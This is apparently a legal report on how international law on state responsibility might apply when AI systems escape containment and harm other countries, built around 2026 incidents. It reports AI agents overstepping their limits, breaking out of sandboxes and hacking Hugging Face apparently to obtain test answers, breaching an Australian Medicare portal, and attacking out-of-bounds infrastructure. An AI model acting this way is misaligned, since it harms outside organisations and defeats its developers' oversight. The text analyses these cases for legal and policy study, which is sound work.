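D would usually have a good defence. The traffic may cross its cables in a fraction of a second and look like any other traffic, and blocking one route may only send it along another. According to Völkerrechtsblog, such a state is likely to avoid liability because the victim can seldom prove that the state knew. But if C tells D that the system depends on a particular computer in D to pass on its traffic, D knows of a specific danger and can disconnect the machine, so its duty is much like B's.

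#### Copies in many countries

If the system copies itself to forty countries and each copy shuts down a different hospital, each copy has caused serious harm by itself, so C could have a claim against every host that learned of its copy and did nothing.

The result changes if the copies work together. Suppose each sends C's main hospital a small amount of traffic, and only the combined traffic takes it offline. The Tallinn experts refused to add up harm from several territories when deciding whether it was serious enough, so no server state would have a duty to act. Patrick criticises this rule because criminals already spread attacks across large networks of hijacked devices, and argues that due diligence is flexible enough to count the combined harm.

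Patrick's approach is more sensible, at least once a state knows its computers are part of a larger attack. Otherwise an AI system could spread itself thinly and prevent any duty from arising. But counting the total would not guarantee compensation. If thirty-nine copies were enough to keep the hospital offline, B could argue that switching off the fortieth would have made no difference.

C would have less trouble with the total in a claim against A. All the copies came from one system, so a careful developer state might have prevented the whole attack by stopping the first escape. C would still have to show that A owed it a duty at that stage.

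### WannaCry and code that a state has lost

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware encrypted files on nearly 250,000 computers and disrupted hospitals in several countries. It relied partly on a leaked tool that the NSA had developed to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Financier Worldwide's *Recent WannaCry ransomware attack likely first of more to come* reports that a group called the Shadow Brokers was offering such tools for sale in August 2016 and put some online for free the following April. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for the attack, while critics faulted the NSA for not disclosing the flaw, according to CCDCOE's *WannaCry (2017)*.

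If North Korea's agents carried out the attack, North Korea is responsible for it. Whether the United States is also responsible for losing the tool is a different question. CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* examines a similar hypothetical case, in which an intelligence service loses its hacking tools and does not tell the companies whose software is at risk. Another country's army then uses the tools in a ransomware campaign.

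According to the guide, there is no realistic way to attribute the ransomware to the state that lost the tools, and a breach of due diligence would be difficult to establish. States have no unqualified duty to keep such tools from others. The leak is also a remote cause of the damage, because someone else had to decide to use the tools. But the state knew about the leak and did not warn the software makers, which the guide treats as a failure to take all feasible measures.

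The objection about remoteness seems weaker when a state knows that its tools are for sale and which software they can break. Marques, writing in March 2026 about AI that states deploy in cyber operations, would judge responsibility by what the state could reasonably foresee. An outsider's interference would then not usually excuse the state if the outsider exploited a known weakness. Applying this reasoning to theft would help WannaCry's victims, but they would still have to prove what the NSA had told Microsoft and when, and that a better warning would have protected them.

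If criminals stole an AI model from a firm in A and used it to attack hospitals in C, the case would raise much the same difficulties. If the model escaped on its own, C could argue that the damage resulted from the firm's loss of control and, if A had a duty to require better containment, from A's failure to do so.

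## What international lawyers have said about AI, 2020 to 2026

Most legal writing on AI and state responsibility concerns weapons. Lawyers broadly accept that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI, a principle restated in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026). An army usually fields the system, and Article 4 attributes the army's conduct to the state, but lawyers disagree about what follows when the system does something that no soldier chose.

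State C's position is weaker because a private firm built and ran the system that disabled its hospitals. But C can still use much of the debate about military AI, especially on unintended harm.

### Tool, agent or organ

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), Boutin considers whose conduct lawyers should examine when a machine makes most of the decisions. The ILC Articles attribute only human conduct to states, so on her reading a state is not responsible for harm that no human act or omission helped to cause. A soldier may formally approve a targeting program's suggestions but be unable to check them, because the program processes more data than a person can follow. Boutin argues that this approval may mean too little to count, and that lawyers should look to the commanders who deployed the program and the officials who adopted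 it.

How far back to look for the relevant human conduct depends on the system. If a soldier uses object recognition as a visual aid and can also see the target, the soldier's conduct is enough. An air-defence system in automatic mode fires before anyone can usefully intervene, so the relevant conduct is the decision to switch it on and the commanders' choice of limits. Boutin is less sure about future systems that might develop beyond human control, because their link to any person could be too weak. She considers treating such a system as an agent acting on the state's instructions under Article 8, but dislikes the implication that a machine could have legal or moral standing of its own.

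In Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta objects that Boutin makes attribution depend on causation, which the International Law Commission deliberately excluded from attribution. Gupta seems right, because an army's decision to field a system is the state's conduct however little the army controls what happens next. But causation matters at the next stage if the obligation forbids a particular kind of harm, because C must then show that the decision led to that harm.

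If A's army ran the system, C would use Boutin's method to trace the harm to the officers who approved its use. If the firm ran it, C would trace the harm to engineers and executives, who are private people. C could then hold A responsible this way only if an official had made one of the relevant decisions.

Boutin also argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses a system. An army that buys a model must find out whether the model can comply with international law, and cannot excuse a failure to do so by saying that the technology is complicated or the supplier is secretive. If A's army bought the firm's model without testing it and the army's copy escaped, C could challenge the purchase as well as the use.

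#### Machines as agents of the state

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines an automated defence system guarding an army base at night. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base carrying machetes for protection and do not respond to warnings. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, and authorises fire after they mistakenly confirm that the group is hostile. Pacholska thinks the state has probably not broken the rule against attacking civilians if the mistake was honest and reasonable, and the result would be the same without any AI.

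In the other version, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval. Nobody has taken the feasible steps to verify the target, so the state has broken the law. The state is responsible because its commander chose to use the system.

Pacholska worries that this could be unfair to a commander whose system passed its legal review but then failed in conditions like those it was tested in. She suggests that if armies ever field weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, the law could treat those weapons as agents of the state and attribute their conduct to it directly. The ICJ once defined an agent of the United Nations broadly, as any person through whom the organisation acts, and she sees no reason why that definition could not extend to objects. She presents this as a proposal for new law, and does not suggest holding the machines themselves accountable.

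Gupta replies that a useful idea may have no basis in the existing rules, which assume human conduct throughout. The ICJ's definition also refers to a "person". Pacholska's proposal would also need a limit, because Article 7 excludes what a soldier does as a private person, and a machine never acts as one. Everything an escaped army system did might therefore count as A's conduct for as long as it ran, perhaps even after a stranger had copied and altered it.

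The proposal would not help C much against a private developer's home state, because the system would be an agent of whoever deployed it. In the hospital case, that is the firm.

#### Lee's doubt about autonomous systems

The legal scholar Jaemin Lee doubts that responsibility can be settled until lawyers decide what AI is. As Verfassungsblog summarises the argument, AI systems may eventually become independent enough to need legal personality, and it would then be problematic to hold creators or owners responsible for acts they neither knew about nor controlled.

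Gupta answers that the existing rules are enough for present systems. Even where attribution fails, a state may be responsible for its own failure to prevent the harm. If the law recognised an AI system as a person, C could still claim that A took too little care, much as Iran was responsible for failing to stop the militants at the American embassy.

Gupta accepts that AI systems might one day move through computer networks so freely that no state is clearly connected to them, but wrote in November 2024 that this had not yet happened. The connection was still clear in the 2026 escapes that EJIL:Talk! lists, all of which involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

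### Whether the state must have meant it

A state can breach many international obligations without being at fault. This rule suits states because they act through thousands of officials, who may all have had different intentions. It also helps victims, who can usually prove what a government did more easily than why it did it. Whether an obligation requires fault matters more when an AI system escapes, because there may be no one who intended the harm.

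#### The ban on force

The ban on the use of force in Article 2(4) of the UN Charter is the most disputed case. A growing number of governments say that a cyber operation can be a use of force even without physical damage, provided its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. An operation that disabled several hospitals could qualify.

Most specialists think a state breaks the ban on using force only if it uses force intentionally, but they disagree about what it must intend. The strictest version requires the state to hit the target it meant to hit. Most of those who discuss the point prefer a version that requires the state to have meant to use force against the country it struck. The broadest version also treats it as a breach when a state means to bomb one country and hits another by mistake. A state whose spying program accidentally destroys data would not break the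 ban under any of the three.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that a state can breach the prohibition without intent or negligence. Supporters of an intent requirement point out that a threat of force must be intentional, and that the same article bans both threats and uses of force. Buchan replies that using force and threatening it are different acts, so the rules against them need not share every element.

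The two sides also disagree about the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which the United States attributed to an outdated map. China complained that the bombing violated its sovereignty and diplomatic law, but did not mention the ban on force. Supporters of the intent requirement infer that China thought a mistake could not breach the ban. Buchan notes that China called the bombing a violation of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and that Russia and Iraq said it violated the UN Charter. Those statements suggest that none of the three governments thought a mistake excused the bombing, but leave some doubt about which rule they thought it broke.

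Other disputes give mixed evidence. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran argued that even a mistake would have been grossly negligent, which implies that carelessness might be enough. When Cameroon accused Nigeria of sending troops onto its land, Nigeria pleaded an honest belief or a reasonable mistake about who owned it. The ICJ did not decide whether that was a defence.

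Buchan's best evidence comes from more recent positions on when a cyber operation is a use of force. Australia and New Zealand consider effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union also refers to expected effects. No published government position on cyberspace requires intent or negligence, although the United States has listed intent as one factor.

The question is still unsettled. A Just Security analysis of Russian drones over Europe concludes that the law is unclear. Another Just Security article, on Ukrainian drones that Russian electronic warfare may have diverted into NATO airspace, treats intent as the critical issue.

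#### Foreseeable effects

Buchan does not want states to be responsible for every accident, so he uses causation as the limit. He would hold a state responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in its position would have foreseen. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) describes a similar shift in the law towards effects, causation and foreseeability.

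For example, suppose a state launches a surveillance drone without checking a forecast of heavy rain and strong winds, and the drone crashes on people in another country. Under Buchan's test, the state has used force unlawfully, even though it only wanted to take pictures. If the forecast was good and freak weather brought the drone down, the state is not responsible.

Buchan distinguishes this test from negligence because a state may be responsible even after taking every reasonable precaution. Suppose a state plants a virus in a nuclear plant's isolated network, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. Buchan would hold the state responsible for the resulting damage despite its efforts to contain the virus, because an escape was reasonably foreseeable. Elsewhere he accepts that if a state has tested a system thoroughly, it may not be foreseeable that an outsider will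 trick the system into attacking the wrong target. The two tests will therefore often give the same answer, and differ mainly when a danger was still obvious after the state had done all it reasonably could.

Buchan also considers software that a state sends to copy data, but that develops an ability nobody gave it and deletes data or shuts down networks instead. He would hold the state responsible unless it had been reasonably confident about how the software would behave. He doubted that technology had reached this stage, but his doubt seems outdated given the OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without being instructed to.

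If A's army had released the hospital system as a spying tool, C could argue on this basis that A had used force without meaning to. C could not use the argument directly against A over the firm's system, because Buchan writes about systems that states deploy. An unintended use of force would not automatically be an armed attack. The first Just Security analysis notes that intent may play a different role in deciding whether an armed attack has occurred.

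#### Sovereignty and mistaken self-defence

In an October 2026 essay for EJIL:Talk!, Tsvetelina van Benthem asked whether the duty to respect sovereignty has a mental element, such as intent. The question arises when a state uses an AI model to defend itself and the model, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it, launches an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. Van Benthem uses the Tallinn Manual's two grounds for a breach, which concern effects on the victim state's territory and government functions. This gives the victim state some reason to argue that intent is unnecessary.

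Ashley Deeks of the University of Virginia has studied mistakes by AI systems that help a state decide whether to use force, such as an autonomous defence that responds instantly to an apparent attack. She finds very little international law on how much care a state must take with such systems. In her view, a state must currently at least act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way.

Deeks's standard could produce a different result from Buchan's. Suppose A's automated defence mistakes harmless traffic from C for an attack and shuts down a hospital network. If A had tested the system properly but knew that some errors would remain, A might be responsible under Buchan's standard but not under Deeks's.

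The table shows how the main obligations would apply if A's army ran the system and it escaped by accident. If a private firm owned the system instead, only the last obligation would help C directly.

| Obligation | Is fault necessary? | Effect of an accidental escape |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use force | Disputed; most specialists require intent | On Buchan's view, a breach if serious harm was foreseeable |
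| Not to threaten force | Yes, an intention to use it | No breach |
| Not to intervene in another state's affairs | Yes, because coercion requires intent | No breach |
| To respect sovereignty | Unsettled | Possibly a breach |
| Not to attack civilians in war | Disputed | An honest and reasonable mistake may not be a breach |
| To prevent harm to other states | A lack of due care, but no bad intent | A breach if A was careless |

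The dispute over attacks on civilians shows how much can depend on an obligation's wording. Some lawyers say the basic rule against such attacks has no mental element, because the treaty mentions wilfulness only when it defines the corresponding war crime. But Pacholska cites a 2005 decision of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The Commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but did not hold Eritrea responsible, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

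### Whether a malfunction is an excuse

Even if C proves a breach, A may argue that the system malfunctioned. Article 23 of the ILC Articles excuses a state for *force majeure*, which means an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to meet the obligation. A common example is a pilot whose damaged aircraft enters foreign airspace. The excuse does not apply if compliance only became difficult or expensive. A state also loses the excuse if its own conduct produced the situation or it had accepted the risk.

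Pacholska says that a simple mechanical fault in a weapon usually counts as force majeure, but that a design flaw may show that the state failed to review the weapon properly before using it. Most AI escapes would probably be closer to a design flaw, because the computers work normally but the system carries out its task in a way that its developers did not want and had not prevented.

Suppose A's army runs the hospital system and ignores an evaluator's warning about it. A cannot then claim that the escape was unforeseen. It might argue that the system became irresistible once it had copied itself abroad, and that may be true. But the army could have switched the system off after the warning, so the army's inaction produced the situation.

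C would find it harder to show that A had accepted the risk. The International Law Commission said that a state must accept a risk unequivocally and towards the states to which it owes the obligation. Running a dangerous experiment in secret would hardly meet that condition.

A's excuse would be much stronger if competent tests had found nothing wrong, and an unknown fault in a widely used chip then connected the system to the internet. The Commission accepted that a state can rely on force majeure even if it contributed to the event unwittingly and in good faith. C could reply that an escape is a foreseeable kind of accident, even if nobody could have predicted how this one would happen. A court might reject that reply if A had good reason to trust the chip.

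Verfassungsblog also expects states to cite the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why an AI system behaves as it does. Gupta thinks this defence would probably succeed as long as the state could show it had regulations in place. That seems too generous to states. A developer that knows it cannot predict a system has reason to contain it more carefully, and a government that knows this should require the developer to do so.

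Force majeure adds little when C's complaint is only that A failed to supervise a private firm. That duty requires reasonable efforts, so if A could do nothing to prevent the escape, it probably did not breach the duty. If the excuse succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether A should still compensate C for its losses.

### Regulation and general warnings

Boutin argues that states must regulate private AI developers where necessary. She relies on Corfu Channel and on human rights treaties, which require governments to take reasonable steps to protect people from private companies. A firm's international business does not excuse a state from this duty, because each state must regulate the companies within its own jurisdiction. She also cites a 2019 Council of Europe study, which found that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges governments to legislate against violations by technology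 firms.

The human rights argument gives C limited help, because human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, and the patients in C are outside A's. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI requires its parties to keep activities involving AI consistent with their human rights obligations, but Verfassungsblog points out that it makes exceptions for national defence and national security.

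Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's argument for a duty to regulate AI has a similar limit. A system that could cause human extinction would threaten A's own population, so their argument could show that A must regulate it without showing that A owes this duty to C. The argument might not cover a less powerful system that could disable hospitals.

The Partnership on AI noted that an AI system's unpredictable behaviour may weaken a state's responsibility. Buchan draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks a state that deploys a system without enough training and testing to predict its behaviour can foresee almost any resulting harm.

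The disagreement depends partly on how precisely one describes the harm. As the 2007 genocide judgment suggests, C should argue only that A could foresee this kind of harm, not an attack on these hospitals by this method.

A general warning that AI could be catastrophic does not make a particular accident foreseeable. In Buchan's drone example, the crash was foreseeable because of the forecast, not because everyone knows that storms occur. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to that forecast is a test result for the particular system. If a public warning about AI were enough, every government with an AI industry could foresee every AI accident, and foreseeability would no longer limit state responsibility.

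Incidents at other firms are better evidence. Buchan would treat a jamming attack on a drone as foreseeable if jamming had previously crashed a similar drone. By that reasoning, C could cite escapes by other companies' systems with comparable abilities and safeguards. A could answer that its firm used stronger containment, but it would need evidence that someone had checked that containment.

Buchan's reasoning does not fully apply to A's regulators, because an army can test a system before deploying it, while a regulator may depend on what the firm reports. Officials may not be able to tell from a general warning which system will escape, but the warning gives them a reason to ask developers for their test results. If A's ministry had read such warnings for years and never asked, C could argue that A ought to have known what the firm's tests would have shown.

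## The AI escapes of 2026 and the host state's responsibility

In 2026 several AI systems built by American companies entered other people's computers without being instructed to, and at least one entered the servers of a foreign government, Australia's. On the public facts as of early December, Australia would probably lose a claim that the United States was responsible for that breach, mainly because nothing suggests that US officials knew of the danger in time. The United States would find it harder to defend against a similar claim over a breach in 2027.

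### Hugging Face and the other incidents

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to measure this accurately and confined them to an environment with no direct internet access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, dates the start of the escape to around 9 July. The models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, apparently to get the answers to the test.

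Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on 18 or 19 July, and announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. US officials therefore knew by about the time of the announcement, but neither they nor OpenAI have said publicly whether the officials knew earlier.

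The attack is a poor test of state responsibility because Hugging Face is an American company headquartered in New York. Another country would have a claim only if the attack harmed machines or customers on its territory. The incident matters more as a warning to US officials, who could no longer say after 21 July that they had never heard of an AI system leaving a laboratory and attacking an unrelated organization.

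Beginning in May, an AI system also made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a German wiki. These would be tedious to undo, but they are far less serious than the disabling of medical facilities, which the Czech Republic gives as an example of serious harm. Even if the site's operators are in Germany, which accepts a binding duty of due diligence, Germany would struggle to show that the harm was serious enough. The timing of the edits may help a claimant more than the damage they did, because they began before the Australian breach and could have alerted US officials, if any official knew of them and knew whose system was responsible.

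Anthropic has had incidents too. According to the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent*, it caught its agents attacking another organisation's infrastructure in August, and the attacks continued for hours after its own logs showed that the target was out of bounds. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* also describes an AI agent trying to insert malicious code into an open-source project, and notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that the agents had breached. Developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed no containment failures by late July, but some failures may have gone undisclosed.

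### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a portal that the agency Services Australia runs for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament. The table uses Australian dates, but some American accounts put the breach on 18 June because of the time difference.

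| Date in Australia | Event | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August (11 August in the US) | OpenAI has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI |
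| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| 15 September | The team confirms that the portal is vulnerable | Services Australia |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials | The Australian government |
| 24 September (23 September in New York) | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has announced the breach during the UN General Assembly | The public |

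OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. It said its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or passwords, deleted anything, or kept its access. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent also reached three other systems in June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

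### Was the breach an act of the United States?

No public evidence suggests that the intrusion was attributable to the United States. OpenAI is a private company, so its engineers are not state organs, and researching medical spending is not a public power that American law gave the company. Australia would therefore have to prove that US officials instructed OpenAI, or that they directed or controlled what it did. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in a Lowy Institute article that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes unauthorised access by its models during internal training and evaluation.

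A contract between OpenAI and an American agency would help Australia's case only if it showed that officials had chosen the portal as a target or supervised the agent while it ran. A contract for research on health spending would be far from enough, because the task was lawful. The NSA's reported request that companies pause their cryptography research does not help either, because it concerned different work.

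The Hugging Face test is somewhat closer to the work a government might order, because intelligence agencies have reason to want to know how well a model can hack. If an agency had commissioned the test, the order would have been an act of the United States. But OpenAI has described the test as internal. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also says that the agents had no instructions to target Hugging Face, so even an agency that had ordered the test would not have directed the attack.

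Adoption is no more promising as a basis for responsibility, because no American leader appears to have claimed either attack as the country's own or ordered OpenAI to keep the agents running.

### What US officials knew on 18 June

If the breach was not an act of the United States, Australia would have to argue that the US failed to prevent it. That claim depends first on what US officials knew or should have known roughly three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

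They had some general warning signs. KQED reports that in April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a closed-off test system after a researcher dared it to, and then went further than the dare required. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recalls that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had reported that models often tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. In November 2025 it emerged that spies backed by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign.

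Covino and colleagues distinguish these cases from what happened in the summer because people directed the Chinese campaign, and the Mythos model was following a request to escape and attacked no outsider. Before July, nobody had publicly documented an AI system that picked its own target and broke into it against its developer's wishes. The Medicare agent had already done something very similar, but even OpenAI did not know about it.

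California's AI safety law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls. The legislature would not have written this rule unless it thought such deception could happen, and a state legislature's acts count as acts of the United States. The law is therefore some of the best evidence Australia has that US officials understood the general risk.

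But it's still only general. The Bosnian genocide judgment suggests that Australia would need a warning about this developer or this model, and no such warning to an American official has come to light. People at OpenAI came closest to having one, but a private company's knowledge does not count as its government's. Media reports suggest that someone had warned the company that its training methods could lead to an incident like the one at Hugging Face, and its first security hire told KQED that she had worked there on what happens when models hack their way through the systems around them.

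#### What a more careful government could have learned

Australia could instead rely on constructive knowledge and argue that a careful government would have asked OpenAI what its internal models were doing. That argument is weaker for the Medicare breach because OpenAI had the records and still did not find the breach until August, after reviewing billions of runs. A rule requiring firms to report escapes would have produced no report in June, because OpenAI did not yet know about the breach.

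A rule about safeguards might have worked better. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the breach happened while it was training an internal model without the safeguards it applies to its public products. An agent researching medical spending presumably needs the internet, so a ban on outside connections would have made little sense. The government could instead have required firms to give any internal model with internet access the same safeguards as a public one, or to monitor its connections in real time.

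That is Australia's strongest argument about June, but it would probably fail. Australia would have to prove that the need for such a rule was already clear, although no government seems to have had one that would have stopped this agent. Australia would also have to prove that those safeguards would have prevented the breach, and only OpenAI holds the technical evidence needed to show that.

### What American law required

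A state's own rules are evidence of how much care it took. There were very few at the federal level. Covino and colleagues found no federal requirement to report on internal models or on incidents involving them. Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary framework, and they want the government to clarify that it covers models as soon as a company starts using them internally, not only before a planned release.

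California's law requires the largest developers to notify the governor's emergency office within 15 days of discovering a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena point out that New York and Illinois define that term identically, in four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage.

The fourth requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running in July. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skills, not deception.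 Their reading fits the wording better, but they still doubt the attack showed enough catastrophic risk to qualify. According to GovAI, California officials said the attack fell below the threshold.

The exclusion would matter less for the Medicare breach, because the agent was not taking a hacking test, but the other conditions would be harder to meet. Nobody has said that the agent tried to deceive OpenAI, and copying files about health spending does little to raise the risk of mass casualties. OpenAI therefore probably had no legal duty to tell any American authority about the breach.

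If the law had covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. The emergency office's knowledge would have counted as knowledge of the United States. The report might have contained little, since the state laws require hardly more than a date and a short summary. Some of them also restrict what officials may pass on from companies' assessments of their internal models, but those restrictions would not excuse the United States under international law.

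To show that it took care, the United States can point out that three of its states had reporting laws for frontier AI when most countries had nothing comparable. Australia could reply that a rule requiring reports only of serious injuries mostly gives officials information they could get from the news. It could add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier, broader bill and signed this one only after its sponsor had softened it. The comparison with Europe also weakens the US case, because OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, although the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation.

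On balance, the American rules were thin, but probably not so thin that the United States violated its international obligations in June. Other governments had done little more about internal models. Five months after the breach, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists measures the committee wants the United Kingdom to add, including controls on internal deployment, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems.

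### Was the harm serious enough?

Australia would also have trouble showing that the harm was serious enough, and the United States would first cite Albanese's own statements. He called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy and said that nobody's personal details appeared to have leaked. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that he said there were no "broader compromises" of the country's network, although he also called the incident "obviously unacceptable".

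The Tallinn experts required "serious adverse consequences", and no hospital or patient appears to have suffered any. Australia could argue that the nature of the target makes up for the small loss, because the agent entered government servers and left a file there. On the French view, such an unauthorised entry would violate sovereignty if a state had made it. But the test file is slight evidence of interference, and the portal publishes statistics. Australia would have a much stronger case if the agent had stopped Medicare from paying doctors.

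The United States could have breached some duties even though no serious harm occurred. Under the Costa Rica and Nicaragua judgment, a state can be at fault for allowing a dangerous project without an assessment, even if no harm follows. But Australia would first have to persuade a court that this environmental rule applies to training an AI model. The United States would answer that nobody in June could have put a research assistant for health statistics in the same risk category as a road along a riverbank.

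### What changed after July

When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach had been over for a month, so nothing US officials did from then on could have prevented the breach. They could still have had a duty to warn, as Albania had in the Corfu Channel, if they learned that Australia was in danger.

Services Australia confirmed on 15 September that the portal was vulnerable, almost five weeks after OpenAI had recorded the weakness. Until then, a criminal or another AI agent could apparently still have used it. An earlier warning would have shortened that period.

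It is not known whether OpenAI told any US agency in August about the Medicare breach. If it did, and the agency said nothing to Canberra, Australia would have a respectable claim about the weeks in which it was not told, though to show much loss it would need evidence that someone had exploited the weakness. If OpenAI told nobody, the United States had nothing to pass on, and Australia could complain only that American officials, who knew what had happened at Hugging Face, did not ask OpenAI whether its models had entered anyone else's computers. That would have been an obvious question, but OpenAI was already searching its records, so asking might not have produced an answer before 11 August.

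The United States could also point to Australia's delays. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice the email, and the prime minister's office heard of it nine days after it arrived. OpenAI bears much of the blame for these delays, because it sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs. A warning from an American cyber agency to its Australian counterpart would probably have reached the government faster, which is one reason to expect governments to give such warnings themselves.

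### What governments have done since

The Australian government has directed its complaints at OpenAI. When Albanese announced the breach, he said he was extremely concerned and that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, ABC News reported. After OpenAI apologised on 29 September, he praised it for being constructive and open since the breach became public. The company promised money for cyber defence and a local response task force. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to a parliamentary inquiry.

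On 10 November the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review that it had commissioned in September, and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny quotes the recommendations that matter most here:

- Recommendation 3 is to consider mandatory reporting, within a fixed time, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including of near misses, for example by protecting developers who disclose them.
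- Recommendation 8 is to consider changes to criminal law. One option is an offence for a company whose model causes harm and which "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

The proposed offence closely resembles the duty that international law may place on states, but it would apply to the developer. It would not apply retroactively to events in June, and the Guardian reported that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator that can impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. Little has changed in law so far, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no reporting duty and sets no start date.

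Albanese's announcement came days after a UN panel warned that existing AI safeguards were breaking down. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026) links that warning to incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The warning makes the risk harder for any government to overlook, but it is not a government's statement of what the law requires.

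By December, Congress had several frontier AI bills before it and had passed none. The United States could cite the bills as proof that its legislators were taking the problem seriously, though a claimant could use them to prove that the legislators knew about it. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

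### Has any state blamed the United States?

No government appears to have publicly alleged that the United States is responsible for any of these incidents. Australia has called the breach unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but has not said that the United States broke an obligation.

A formal Australian claim would have given supporters of a binding duty of due diligence valuable evidence that the duty is customary law. Governments that doubt the duty can now say that when an escaped AI system first entered a foreign government's servers, Australia blamed the developer and began drafting rules for companies.

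That inference deserves little weight. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law treat a failure to react as evidence of acceptance only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Australia knew the main facts by late September, so it could have reacted. But it had little reason to make a legal claim, because it considered the breach minor and there was no sign that US officials had known of it. A government may stay silent because it thinks its evidence is weak, whether or not it thinks the duty exists.

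Australia had political reasons for restraint too. The United States is its closest security partner, and the two governments may have discussed the matter privately. In its published position, Australia says only that states "should" take reasonable steps against harmful activity on their territory, so accusing Washington of breaking a binding duty would have gone beyond Australia's own stated view of the law. A few months of silence from one country about one incident would also be very weak support for a rule that applies to every state.

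Alpert observes that Australia would have assumed a deliberate political choice if the agent had come from a Russian or Chinese firm. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, told KQED that if a foreign state had been behind the Hugging Face incident, Americans would probably call it cyber-espionage, and indictments or sanctions might follow. The rules of attribution are the same for allies and rivals, though such suspicion is understandable. If a Chinese laboratory's model enters an Australian server, Australia will need evidence that Beijing directed it, just as it would have needed evidence against Washington.

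### The same breach in 2027

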